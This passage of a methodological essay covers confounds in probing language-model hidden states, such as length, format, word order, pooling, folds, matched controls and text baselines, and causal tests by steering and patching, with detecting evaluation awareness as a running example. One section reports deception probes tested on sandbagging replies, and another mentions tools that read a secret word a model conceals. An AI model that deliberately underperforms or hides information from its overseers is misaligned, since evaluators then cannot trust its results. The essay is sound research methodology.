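Giving every prompt the same final token removes one template difference, but the opening can still affect the hidden state there. Llama and Mistral models place a fixed marker at the start of every text, but Qwen-2.5-3B doesn't. Ruscio and colleagues gave the Qwen model 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and examined the output of several attention heads at position 64. In two of the heads, the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the output's main direction. So if every target in such a model opened with "The" and every control with "Help", the difference could still show dozens of tokens later. A chat template that starts every prompt with the same marker prevents this.

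Chat templates can also create differences. If the researcher ran her targets through the template and her controls as plain text, every target would end in the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the sets would separate completely at the embeddings. If she used the template for both but gave only the targets a system prompt, the final tokens would match, but attention would carry traces of the system prompt to the end. A list of answer options has a similar effect, because it adds letters, brackets and line breaks to one set. (Devbunova's result on benchmark formats may be a case of this.)

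A full stop at the end of two prompts can have different hidden states because the text before it differs in length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) compared hidden states at the token "-word" in requests such as "Write a 12-word sentence" with those at closing punctuation in prompts that never mention a length. It matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in the other kind with the most similar hidden state. The matched lengths rose together almost in a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

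Style can separate texts of equal length. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into short excerpts of equal length and recorded the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B. With longer excerpts and deeper layers, a linear probe identified the novel with over 90% accuracy. A nonlinear probe distinguished 13 books with 75% accuracy. It confused books by the same author 6.6% to 45.6% of the time and books by different authors 1.5% to 3.3% of the time, which suggests it relied partly on style.

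To test whether word order mattered, Sarfati and colleagues cut the excerpts into blocks and rearranged the blocks at random. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| | Eliot, blocks of 1 token | Eliot, blocks of 4 | Eliot, blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Woolf, blocks of 1 token** | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| **Woolf, blocks of 4** | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| **Woolf, blocks of 32** | 100 | 99 | 92 |

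The probe was still 97% accurate with every token out of place, so it must have relied largely on vocabulary. Accuracy was 92% to 97% when both novels had blocks of the same size and 98% to 100% when the sizes differed. This is probably because the probe could also tell the sets apart by their degree of scrambling, which has nothing to do with either author.

Sarfati and colleagues could also distinguish texts written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. So if a language model writes the test prompts and real users write the everyday requests, the two sets will probably separate by writer.

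### Three kinds of order

Researchers use "order effect" for several problems, one of which concerns the order of the parts within a prompt. Suppose every target reads "Answer in one word. Which river runs through Budapest?" and every control reads "Which river runs through Budapest? Answer in one word.", with a different question in each pair. If we ignore small differences in how the tokenizer handles spaces, both sets contain the same tokens, so their averaged embeddings are identical. The averages differ after the first attention step because a token can't attend to later ones, so the instruction's tokens can attend to the question only in the control prompts.

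This restriction is enough to make order matter. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* notes that without it, and without positional encodings, a token's output would be the same whatever the order of the other tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the restriction also favours the start of a text. Models with positional encodings can learn to favour either end, depending on their training data, so it is hard to predict whether an instruction will affect the hidden states more when it is placed at the start or at the end.

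The order of examples or answer options can cause the same kind of problem. Suppose the researcher is comparing true and false answers, and each prompt ends with a proposed answer, "A" or "B". Her dataset usually lists the correct option first, so 40 of the 50 true answers are "A", compared with 10 of the 50 false ones. A probe that detects only the letter will have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80, even if the model does not represent which answers are true. Worked examples placed before a question have a similar effect if the last one is usually a "yes" in one set and a "no" in the other. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) cites Tan and colleagues, who found that the effect of steering with directions built from contrasting prompts varied widely between inputs, and that much of this variation came from the position and wording of the answer.

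The order of prompts in the data file can distort the score even though it doesn't affect what the model reads. Suppose the file lists 50 targets and then 50 controls, and the researcher cuts it into five consecutive folds of 20. Four of the folds contain only one kind of prompt. A probe that has learned only which label is more common in its training data scores about 10% over all five folds, failing much as it did when she held out one prompt at a time. Shuffled labels mix the two kinds within each fold, and the same probe scores about 42%. The shuffled baseline is therefore the wrong chance level for these folds, and a real but modest effect could score below it.

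File order can also raise the score. Suppose the computer crashes after processing the 50 targets, and the researcher resumes with different numerical settings that shift one coordinate by one standard deviation. That coordinate alone separates targets from controls with an AUROC of 0.76, while shuffled labels average 0.5. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses stratified folds, which give every fold the same mix of labels. Stratification solves the problem with consecutive folds, but preventing the restart problem requires mixing the targets and controls before running the model.

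### Pooling and the deception probe

A 2026 experiment on deception probes shows that the effect of a format change can depend strongly on pooling. The probes were trained to distinguish honest from deceptive replies in role-play dialogues from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They were then tested on replies to multiple-choice questions, some of which involved sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In earlier tests on five small models, probes trained this way had ranked deceptive replies below honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. One suspected cause was the difference in format, since the role-play replies were free dialogue and the sandbagging replies followed a rigid layout.

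The follow-up replaced each of 912 sandbagging replies with a fixed sentence stating only the selected answer. It used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained a separate probe for each pooling rule.

| Pooling | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised the AUROC under full pooling from 0.221 to 0.428 and lowered it under last-four pooling by about as much. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The rise under full pooling is mostly a move towards chance. An AUROC of 0.221 contains as much information about the labels as 0.779, with the ranking reversed, and much of that information was lost when the edit removed the original text. Under last-four pooling, the score started slightly above chance and ended below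 it by a larger margin. After the edit, the replies differed only in the selected answer, so the remaining signal must have come from that answer or from the prompt before it.

The fixed sentence removed the reasoning in the original replies as well as their format, so format is only one possible explanation. In exploratory tests, removing the layout tags alone didn't meaningfully improve the full-reply score, and the fixed sentence barely changed a Gemma model's score under full pooling. The labels were also severely confounded with the source dataset. A score based only on which dataset each question came from had an AUROC of 0.946, so the probes may have been detecting the subject of the questions. Shuffled labels would give an average AUROC of about 0.5 in all four cells of the table, so they wouldn't help to choose between these explanations.

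### Separating length from the prompt

A strong correlation with length does not prove that length explains the separation. Suppose one wording produces answers of 10, 12 and 14 tokens with scores of 5, 6 and 7, and another produces answers of 100, 102 and 104 tokens with scores of 1, 2 and 3. Across all six answers, length and score have a correlation of −0.91. Within each wording, the correlation is +1, so the drop in score comes from the wording rather than the length.

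Alam found a less clear-cut example of this problem while checking a method for locating social bias. The method asks a model questions such as which of two groups is more trustworthy, labels each response fair or unfair, and scores every attention head for both kinds of response. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the resulting map of heads was highly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.950 between halves of the data. When Alam shuffled the fairness labels, the correlation fell to about zero, so the map depended on the labels.

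The first map also looked like a map of response length. Alam built a second map by comparing long responses with short ones, ignoring fairness, and its correlation with the first was −0.950. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was −0.768. A plausible explanation is that choosing a group takes fewer words than declining to choose.

To test this, he asked the Qwen model the same 60 questions in four ways, requesting a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a detailed explanation, or one short sentence. He used the same ten heads throughout. Across all the responses, the heads' score correlated with length at −0.758. The table shows the correlations within each prompt condition.

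| Prompt condition | Responses | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

The correlation with length changes sign under step-by-step reasoning, but +0.224 from 40 responses is compatible with zero, and a cap on response length makes those lengths unreliable. The short-sentence condition is better evidence against length as the explanation. Its responses averaged only 10 tokens and varied little in length, yet the score followed the fairness label closely, so something other than length must have driven it. Alam's outright rejection of the length explanation is slightly too strong, because the direct answers still show a strong correlation with length, although length and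 fairness split the data in nearly the same way in that condition.

The prompt condition alone explained 64% of the variation in the score, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the fairness label. After adjustment for the other factors, the score was high for responses of about 10 tokens, low at about 165, and high again at about 384, so it did not steadily rise or fall with length.

These results don't show that the heads represent fairness. In the short-sentence condition, whether a response counted as unfair matched whether it named one of the groups in 59 of 60 cases, so the score could reflect either. The four prompts also differed in wording, instruction position and response format, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

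The researcher would have the same problem if she cut her test prompts from 60 tokens to 40, because the cuts would also change their wording. To separate the effects of length and wording, she would need long and short versions of both the test prompts and the everyday requests.

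## The case for matched control prompts and text-only baselines

Shuffled-label and untrained-network baselines use the same prompts as the original test, so they can't show which difference between the target and control prompts produces the separation. Some researchers therefore accept a claim about a concept only if the control prompts match the target prompts on every other feature that could separate the two sets. No single design matches all of these features, but each holds some of them fixed.

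The table shows five ways to build a control for the target prompt "The following question is part of a test. Which river runs through Budapest?" The token counts treat each word and punctuation mark as one token, although a real tokenizer may split some words.

| Design | Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "The following question is from my daughter. Which river runs through Budapest?" | question, layout, most of the opening | several words, and one token of length |
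| Equal-token template | "The following question is part of a letter. Which river runs through Budapest?" | also length and the position of every word | one word |
| Neutral padding | "This sentence is here to take up space. Which river runs through Budapest?" | question and length | everything in the opening sentence |
| Length bands | "Help me word an email to my landlord about the heating." | length, to within the width of a band | subject, task, wording, layout |
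| Scrambled text | the equal-token pair, with both prompts jumbled in the same way | vocabulary, length, positions | one word |

Under mean pooling, even a one-word difference can separate the sets completely, as the opening sentence did in the untrained network. Researchers can avoid this by averaging only over the question's tokens, which have the same embeddings in both prompts.

That still doesn't show whether the model responds to the concept of a test or to the word "test", so she also needs several wordings. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wrappers that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use. He paired each of the first six with each of the second six and used the same task texts in all 36 pairs. Two difference-of-means directions from the same pair of wrappers, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity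 of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. Adding more questions under one wrapper would measure that wrapper's effect more precisely, but wouldn't show whether other wordings have the same effect.

Padding is useful when the control has no wrapper. The bare question has 6 tokens and the target has 15, so the researcher adds nine tokens of filler. But the following always holds:

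difference in length = difference in content length + difference in filler

If the content of the target and control prompts differs by nine tokens, a researcher can equalise length or filler, but not both. She can use both padded and bare controls instead. Length can't explain a separation between the targets and the padded controls, and a separation from the bare controls can't be due to filler. If a direction fitted on one comparison also separates targets from controls in the other, neither length nor filler alone can be responsible.

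With length bands, a researcher can use naturally written prompts, keeping equal numbers of targets and controls in each band and discarding the rest. Devbunova used a version called histogram matching to give chat prompts the same distribution of lengths as benchmark questions. This can discard a lot of data. If targets average 60 tokens and controls 40, with a standard deviation of 10, narrow bands keep on average no more than 16 of every 50 prompts. The remaining prompts are unusually short targets and unusually long controls. Wider bands keep more, but in a band from 45 to 55 tokens, the targets would still average about 1.6 tokens longer than the controls.

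In the scrambled-text control, the target might become "through a river question The part. test Budapest is Which following of runs?", and the control would have "letter" in place of "test". If the sets still separate, vocabulary alone is enough to separate them, though the model may still represent tests, since a single word can evoke the concept. If they no longer separate, the reason may be that the model processes jumbled text badly. To check, the researcher can scramble two sets that vocabulary alone should separate, such as questions about rivers and questions about cooking, and see whether they still do.

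### Crossing the concept with the format

A two-by-two design varies the concept and the format separately:

| | Test | Not a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark layout** | "Test item 4. Which river runs through Budapest? (A) Danube (B) Rhine" | "Holiday plan 4. Which river runs through Budapest? (A) Danube (B) Rhine" |
| **Conversation** | "I'm testing you. Which river runs through Budapest, by the way?" | "I'm planning a holiday. Which river runs through Budapest, by the way?" |

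Suppose a direction gives prompts 1 extra point for a benchmark layout and 0.2 for being a test. A study that compares only the top-left cell with the bottom-right one finds a gap of 1.2 and can't tell how much of it comes from the layout. With all four cells, the researcher can compute:

concept effect = ½ × (gap between test and non-test in benchmark layout + the same gap in conversation)

This gives 0.2. She should also report the two gaps separately, because a large gap in one format and none in the other could give the same average as two moderate gaps. A stricter test is to fit the probe on one format and score it on the other.

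Devbunova trained two kinds of probe. The first trained only on benchmark-style evaluations and casual everyday prompts. She held out none of these prompts for testing, because format alone lets a probe separate them with nearly 100% accuracy. The second trained on 80% of the prompts from all four cells, which cross format with label, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% was high. Crossing removes the correlation between format and label, but her four cells also came from different sources. A random split puts all four sources in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well by recognising each source.

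### Baselines that see only the text

Matching controls only for the features a researcher has thought of. A text-only baseline can reveal others. The researcher trains a classifier on surface features of the same prompts, using the same labels and folds as for the hidden states, and compares the two held-out scores. The features might be length alone, word counts (a "bag of words"), counts of short word sequences (n-grams), or the dataset or category each prompt came from.

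Noël ran this check on 400 prompts that several studies use to measure evaluation awareness. Length alone separated test prompts from everyday ones with an AUROC of only 0.595, so matching for length would have seemed almost unnecessary. A bag-of-words classifier with a 725-word vocabulary reached 0.993, and averaged 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated test prompts, while "write" and "message" indicated everyday ones.

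The score of 0.993 for Noël's text classifier reflects differences in the prompts themselves, so any direction that tracks format or source will separate them. The score doesn't show that word counts outperform hidden states, because the classifier trained on labels from this set, whereas the published directions came from other prompts.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) goes further by testing its probes on queries with deliberately misleading surface cues. The probes predict what kinds of capability a query requires, and a prediction counts as correct only if it is right on every axis of the classification. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

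| Queries | Hidden-state probe | Bag of words | N-grams | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| Misleading | 60.5 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grows from 8 to 22 points, which is good evidence that it uses something these baselines miss. But the probe's accuracy falls by 34 points, so unless the misleading queries are also harder in other ways, it must have relied partly on the same surface cues.

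The choice of baseline strongly affects how much hidden states seem to add. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), probes predict whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, with an AUROC 0.11 higher than weighted word counts and 0.16 higher than a classifier applied to the model's written reasoning. However, adding hidden states to a combination of the other predictors raises the AUROC only from 0.705 to 0.772, and the interval for the gain (−0.001 to +0.137) includes zero. A predictor fitted to the model's uncertainty does about as well as the probe.

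*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) shows how a weak baseline can make hidden states look better. It searches for dimensions of style, such as formality, without using labels. Principal components of the text mostly captured response length and shared vocabulary, and their precision against human judgements was 38.4%, compared with 72.8% for hidden states from Qwen3.5-4B. But principal components capture whatever varies most, and length may vary more than style. A classifier trained to detect formality from words would have been a stronger baseline.

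### Folds that keep related prompts together

Matched controls give every prompt a near copy with the opposite label, which can make a held-out score misleadingly low. Suppose the researcher has 50 matched pairs, the question determines most of each hidden state, and she holds out one prompt at a time. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour will give the Budapest target the label of the Budapest control, make the same mistake on every other prompt, and score 0%. Rewordings that share a label have the opposite effect, because matching a prompt to its rewording pushes the score towards 100%.

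Each fold therefore has to hold out both members of a pair and every rewording. What else it should hold out depends on the claim. Holding out whole wrappers tests whether the separation extends to new ways of announcing a test. Holding out source texts ensures that the probe isn't tested on passages it was trained on, and holding out topics tests whether the probe works beyond geography. If all the targets come from one dataset and all the controls from another, holding out either dataset removes one of the labels from training, so no choice of folds can rule out the source as the explanation for the separation.

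Noël kept repeated texts in the same fold, but this only lowered the bag-of-words AUROC from 0.994 to 0.993 because his 400 prompts contained 395 distinct texts. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used stricter groups to study how models learn to choose between two names in a sentence. They selected attention heads on one set of prompts, then divided the remaining material into two groups that shared neither names nor sentence templates. They computed replacement outputs for the heads on one group and measured the effect on the other. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled templates first and then prompts within each template, so that many prompts from one template didn't count as independent evidence.

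Balancing a confound across the whole dataset may not be enough if the folds are unbalanced. Suppose the researcher has four topics, with prompts of these lengths:

| Topic | Test prompt | Everyday prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Cooking | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Law | 20 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Sport | 20 tokens | 10 tokens |

Both kinds of prompt average 15 tokens, so a t-test finds no difference in length. But holding out the two river prompts leaves test prompts that average 16.7 tokens and everyday prompts that average 13.3. A classifier trained only on length then labels longer prompts as tests and gets both river prompts wrong. It also gets both prompts wrong when any other topic is held out, so its accuracy is 0%.

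Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, devised this example with runs in a brain scanner instead of topics. If each fold holds out one topic of each kind, accuracy returns to 50%. Randomly choosing which prompt in each topic is longer also gives 50% on average, but any single study would score 0%, 75% or 100%. In general, they recommend analysing control variables, design variables and simulated noise in exactly the same way as the main data. Here the t-test missed a problem that a length classifier scored on the same folds would have revealed.

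The same lengths can also produce a perfect score if the researcher has several such prompts per topic and fits a separate probe to each topic, because every probe can learn its own rule, such as "tests are shorter" for rivers and "tests are longer" for law. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that brain-imaging classifiers can pick up confounds that classical analyses remove. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, explain that confounds running in opposite directions in different participants tend to cancel in a classical average, but classification accuracy has no direction, so a confound raises it in every participant.

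Two sets with matched averages can still differ in spread. Görgen and colleagues describe a study with 12 left and 3 right button presses per run and one estimate for each hand. An average of 3 presses has about twice the standard deviation of an average of 12. On a single coordinate with equal means, the AUROC is 0.5, but an off-centre threshold can label up to 58% of cases correctly. Mean pooling can create a similar difference in spread when one set has longer prompts, so a linear probe's accuracy can exceed chance even if its AUROC doesn't.

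### Matching compared with regression

If the researcher can't rewrite her prompts, she can try to remove length from the hidden states. Confound regression fits a straight line between length and each coordinate, then subtracts the line's prediction:

corrected coordinate = coordinate − (a + b × length)

Simply giving length to the probe as an extra input would be counterproductive, as *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out, because the probe would then use it to make predictions. (Conditional probing avoids this by subtracting the baseline's own score.)

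Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, compared matching with regression. They predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people and treated brain size as the confound. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. They matched the groups by discarding 40% to 46% of the sample, until gender and brain size were no longer significantly correlated. Many of the scores rose after matching, although they should have fallen.

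Matching had discarded people who were harder than average to classify. In a simulated dataset chosen to show the effect clearly, matching raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier was wrong about 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the rest. Matching prompts by length band could raise accuracy in the same way. If mean pooling dilutes the signal in long tests, those tests are the hardest to classify, and matching for length will discard them first.

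A researcher who writes a control for every target avoids this bias because they discard no data. Snoek and colleagues extend the warning to matching done in advance in their preprint, but in the abstract of the published version, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), they criticise only matching done after data collection.

Regressing out the confound had the opposite effect, pushing some scores significantly below chance. If length predicts the label almost perfectly, regressing it out of all 100 prompts leaves no coordinate with much relation to the label across the whole set. A coordinate that is higher for targets in the training folds must then be lower for targets in the held-out fold, so the probe learns the wrong sign. In simulated noise with 1,000 features and a confound that correlated perfectly with the label, accuracy fell to 0%.

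The solution is to estimate a and b from the training prompts only, then apply them to the held-out ones. In Snoek and colleagues' simulations, this brought accuracy on noise back to 50%. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that regression within folds predicted performance on new data better than regression on the whole dataset, though results were mixed when the confound's distribution changed between datasets.

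The bias may have affected an earlier dispute over whether brain activity represents the rule a person is following. Todd and colleagues found that reaction times differed between rules, and that regressing them out of the whole dataset eliminated much of the above-chance decoding. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the regression itself may have caused the drop. They note that Woolgar and colleagues, who adjusted for reaction time while estimating each activity pattern, still found widespread decoding.

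Even when fitted within folds, a regression that removes length can also remove part of the effect of interest. Suppose targets average 60 tokens and controls 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each set, and one coordinate is 1 for targets and 0 for controls. The coordinate doesn't depend directly on length, but because targets are longer, the fitted line has a slope of 0.025 per token, and subtracting it halves the gap between the sets. Ordinary linear regression also removes only straight-line relationships, so a nonlinear probe may still find traces of length.

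For prompts, matching by construction is usually the better choice, because writing another control takes little effort. Regression can handle differences that the researcher can't match. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, could control the length of famous names in advance but not the length of names from participants' own lives, so it regressed out length separately in each training and test split.

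A correction is also worth checking. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests whether the brain data still predict each confound and whether each confound still predicts the outcome. The researcher could similarly train a probe to predict length from the corrected hidden states.

### What matching can't settle

Matching can remove part of the concept being studied. Real tests often have numbered questions and answer options, and a model may recognise tests by these features. If a researcher gives everyday requests the same layout, she is testing the narrower claim that the model recognises tests by something other than layout. Snoek and colleagues acknowledge that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". Todd and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Discover Magazine, limit their concern to claims that a brain region represents a type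 of information, and don't object to claims that it can predict behaviour. Similarly, a monitor that only has to flag tests in one fixed system can legitimately use layout. To support a claim about what the model represents, a researcher needs both the matched and unmatched scores, because the difference between them shows how much the result depends on layout.

Rewriting can also add artefacts. Devbunova checked her rewritten prompts for leftovers such as "Answer:" fields, which could have revealed the format. The rewriting model's style is harder to remove. Researchers can run both sets of prompts through the same rewriter, so that its style no longer correlates with the label, and then repeat the text-only baseline.

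A control prompt can't match the target prompt in every respect, because a model gives identical texts identical hidden states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) avoids this problem in an unusual setting, where it tests tools for reading a secret word from the hidden states of models that conceal it. In one condition, every model receives the same request for a hint and has to give the same neutral reply, so the reply can't reveal the word. This works only because the secret comes from somewhere other than the request and the reply. The invented study can't use this design, because the information that a prompt is a test has to come from the prompt.

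A matched comparison can rule out only the features it matched as explanations. Using several wrappers makes the evidence stronger, because one confound is less likely to run through all of them. Noël compares using a single wrapper to treating the words in an experiment as if they were the whole language, a mistake Herbert Clark criticised in psychology in 1973.

A model may represent a concept even when a text classifier can separate the prompts. The words "part of a test" are good evidence that a prompt is a test, so a model that represents tests would use them too. If the classifier succeeds, researchers can't use the dataset to distinguish such a model from one that registers only the words. However, by the data-processing inequality, a sufficiently capable text classifier could match any probe. The baseline should therefore include only features that would undermine the claim if they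 explained the separation, such as length, layout or individual words.

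## The case for intervening on the hidden state

Even well-matched controls do not show whether the model uses the information a classifier can read from its hidden states. Some researchers think that no separation baseline can show this, and that testing it requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

### Encoded and used information

A hidden state encodes a property if a probe can recover the property from it. The model uses the property if changing the part of the hidden state that encodes it changes the output.

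Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed early on, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, that a model can encode a property without needing it. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

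Much of the tense information that probes found came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell considerably but stayed above chance, and it was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task in which the networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and probes detected it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task.

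Recent studies describe similar mismatches. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model chose a wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. The vectors for the objects revealed the count in the final layer but didn't influence the answer there, while in the middle layers they influenced the answer but barely revealed the count. So a weak probe result doesn't show that a layer is unimportant.

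Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property and checking whether the model gets worse. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and continued until no probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They applied this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, to BERT's final hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The table gives accuracy in percent.

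| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word prediction beforehand | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

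Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase starts, but of the two, only removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction. The random directions show that removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys word prediction almost regardless of which ones are removed, so the drop to 7.1% in the first row is little evidence about grammar.

In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was masked, removing the directions that encode phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task. Elazar and colleagues warn that the removed directions may carry features that merely correlate with the property.

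### Three interventions and their predictions

To intervene in the invented study, the researcher needs a behaviour that differs between tests and everyday use. Suppose the model agrees to borderline requests 50% of the time in everyday prompts, but 30% in prompts explicitly presented as tests. Let d be her difference-of-means direction, scaled to length 1.

She can steer the model by adding the direction to the hidden state h of an everyday prompt at layer 14:

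new h = h + α × d

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If the direction represents the concept of a test, adding it should make the model agree less often, moving the rate from 50% towards 30%. Subtracting it on test prompts should move the rate from 30% towards 50%.

She can also remove the direction, by subtracting whatever component each hidden state has along it:

new h = h − (h · d) × d

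All prompts then have the same score along d, so the 20-point gap between the two kinds of prompt should shrink. If agreement instead falls equally for both, she has probably just damaged the model.

Finally, she can replace a hidden state, which researchers call activation patching. She runs the model on a test prompt and saves the vector at one layer and token. Then she runs it on the matched everyday prompt, substitutes the saved vector at the same place, and lets the model finish. The usual measure is:

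recovery = (rate after replacement − everyday rate) / (test rate − everyday rate)

If the rate falls from 50% to 34%, recovery is 0.8. Replacing the hidden state copies the whole vector, so high recovery shows that the hidden state matters but not which direction in it is responsible.

A null result is hard to interpret in all three tests, because the researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer or strength, or measured a behaviour that doesn't depend on whether the model represents the prompt as a test.

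### Controls for an intervention

A large enough push in any direction can change what a model does. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from a category labelled "social". A random direction lowered the measured share by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The real direction had much larger effects. At the lower strength, it raised the share by 23.7 points or lowered it by 17.8, relative to the random direction. But the paper used only one random direction, and others might have had different effects.

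*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used stricter controls. Its real directions increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of control direction produced gains near zero. One kind had the same length as the real direction, and another came from shuffled labels. The third disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did, which is a fairer comparison than matching length because vectors of equal length needn't be equally disruptive. Each comparison used only 20 control directions, so the paper doesn't treat their spread as a formal significance test.

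Directions computed from shuffled labels can remain aligned with the real direction, a weakness that *SteerCheck* (2026) examines. Suppose a researcher randomly flips the sign of each matched pair's difference before averaging. If the part shared by all the differences is as long as the part that varies, the resulting direction has a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with the real one more than half the time. Adding pairs doesn't help, because both parts of the shuffled average shrink at the same rate. The effects of positively and negatively aligned directions cancel on average, so the researcher should compare the real effect with the spread of the shuffled effects as well as with their average.

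When a researcher replaces a hidden state in one prompt with one from another, the two prompts should be as similar as possible apart from the property being tested. Copying a hidden state from a benchmark question into an email to a landlord also transfers traces of the question's subject and layout. It is better to use the same question in both prompts, and copy the hidden state from the version introduced as "part of a test" into the version introduced as "part of a letter". As a control, the researcher can copy a hidden state into the letter version from another non-test wording of the same length, which would show how much the swap itself changes the model's behaviour.

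### Information that survives removal

*Refit the Probe* tests whether removing a probe's direction also removes the information. As its models read a sequence, they had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity), the combined result of a series of permutations, and how many brackets were open. The five kinds of model trained for the paper included transformers and several recurrent networks, all with four layers and 128-dimensional hidden states.

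In the paper's experiments, a new probe was trained on the hidden states after the direction was removed. For a transformer on the bracket task, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. For Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, accuracy on parity was 0.987 before removal and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 runs, removing one direction and retraining the probe left its accuracy within 0.02 of the original.

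The paper gives the example of a hidden state that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). Removing the direction of a probe that reads the first coordinate leaves (0, y). If the later layers read the second coordinate, the model's behaviour doesn't change, even though it needs y. If they read the first, its behaviour collapses, even though y is still available. So an ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged doesn't show that the information was unnecessary, and one that disrupts behaviour doesn't show that the model had no other copy.

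The paper then applied iterative nullspace projection, as Elazar and colleagues had done. On parity and permutations, it reports that removing one direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set of directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets of the same size. The difference between removing one direction and removing the larger set may be smaller than these figures suggest, since an appendix reports that removing a single direction reduced accuracy by 19% and 32% in two parity models.

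On the bracket task, the procedure removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing that many at random reduced performance by 31% to 64%. The comparison is clearer when only 32 directions are removed. The transformer's performance then fell by 83% with the probe's directions and by 4% with random ones.

Most of these removals were incomplete. In one type of recurrent network, a new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy afterwards. Incomplete removal doesn't undermine the large drops, but it would have made a small drop uninformative. Only one run gives good evidence that a model didn't need the information. In that run, removing 23 directions left a new probe close to chance, and the model performed as well as before. But the method removes only what a linear probe can read, so the information could have survived in another form.

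The paper also reports experiments that replaced hidden states in a pre-trained Mamba model. On parity, swapping the vector after the second-to-last layer recovered 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score, although removing any single direction there had little effect. The same swap after the last layer recovers 100% automatically, because no later layer mixes in information from other tokens.

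### Replacing a state with a mapped version

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) used replacement to study how changing the instruction affects a hidden state. They gave a model the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "Are there people in this image?" and "How many people are in this image?" They looked for a single rule that would turn the final prompt token's hidden state under the first prompt into the one under the second.

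They fitted five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the last:

1. Add the same vector to every hidden state.
2. Also rotate or reflect the hidden states and scale them all by one factor.
3. Scale each rotated axis separately.
4. Allow any linear mixture of the coordinates (an affine map).
5. Use a small neural network.

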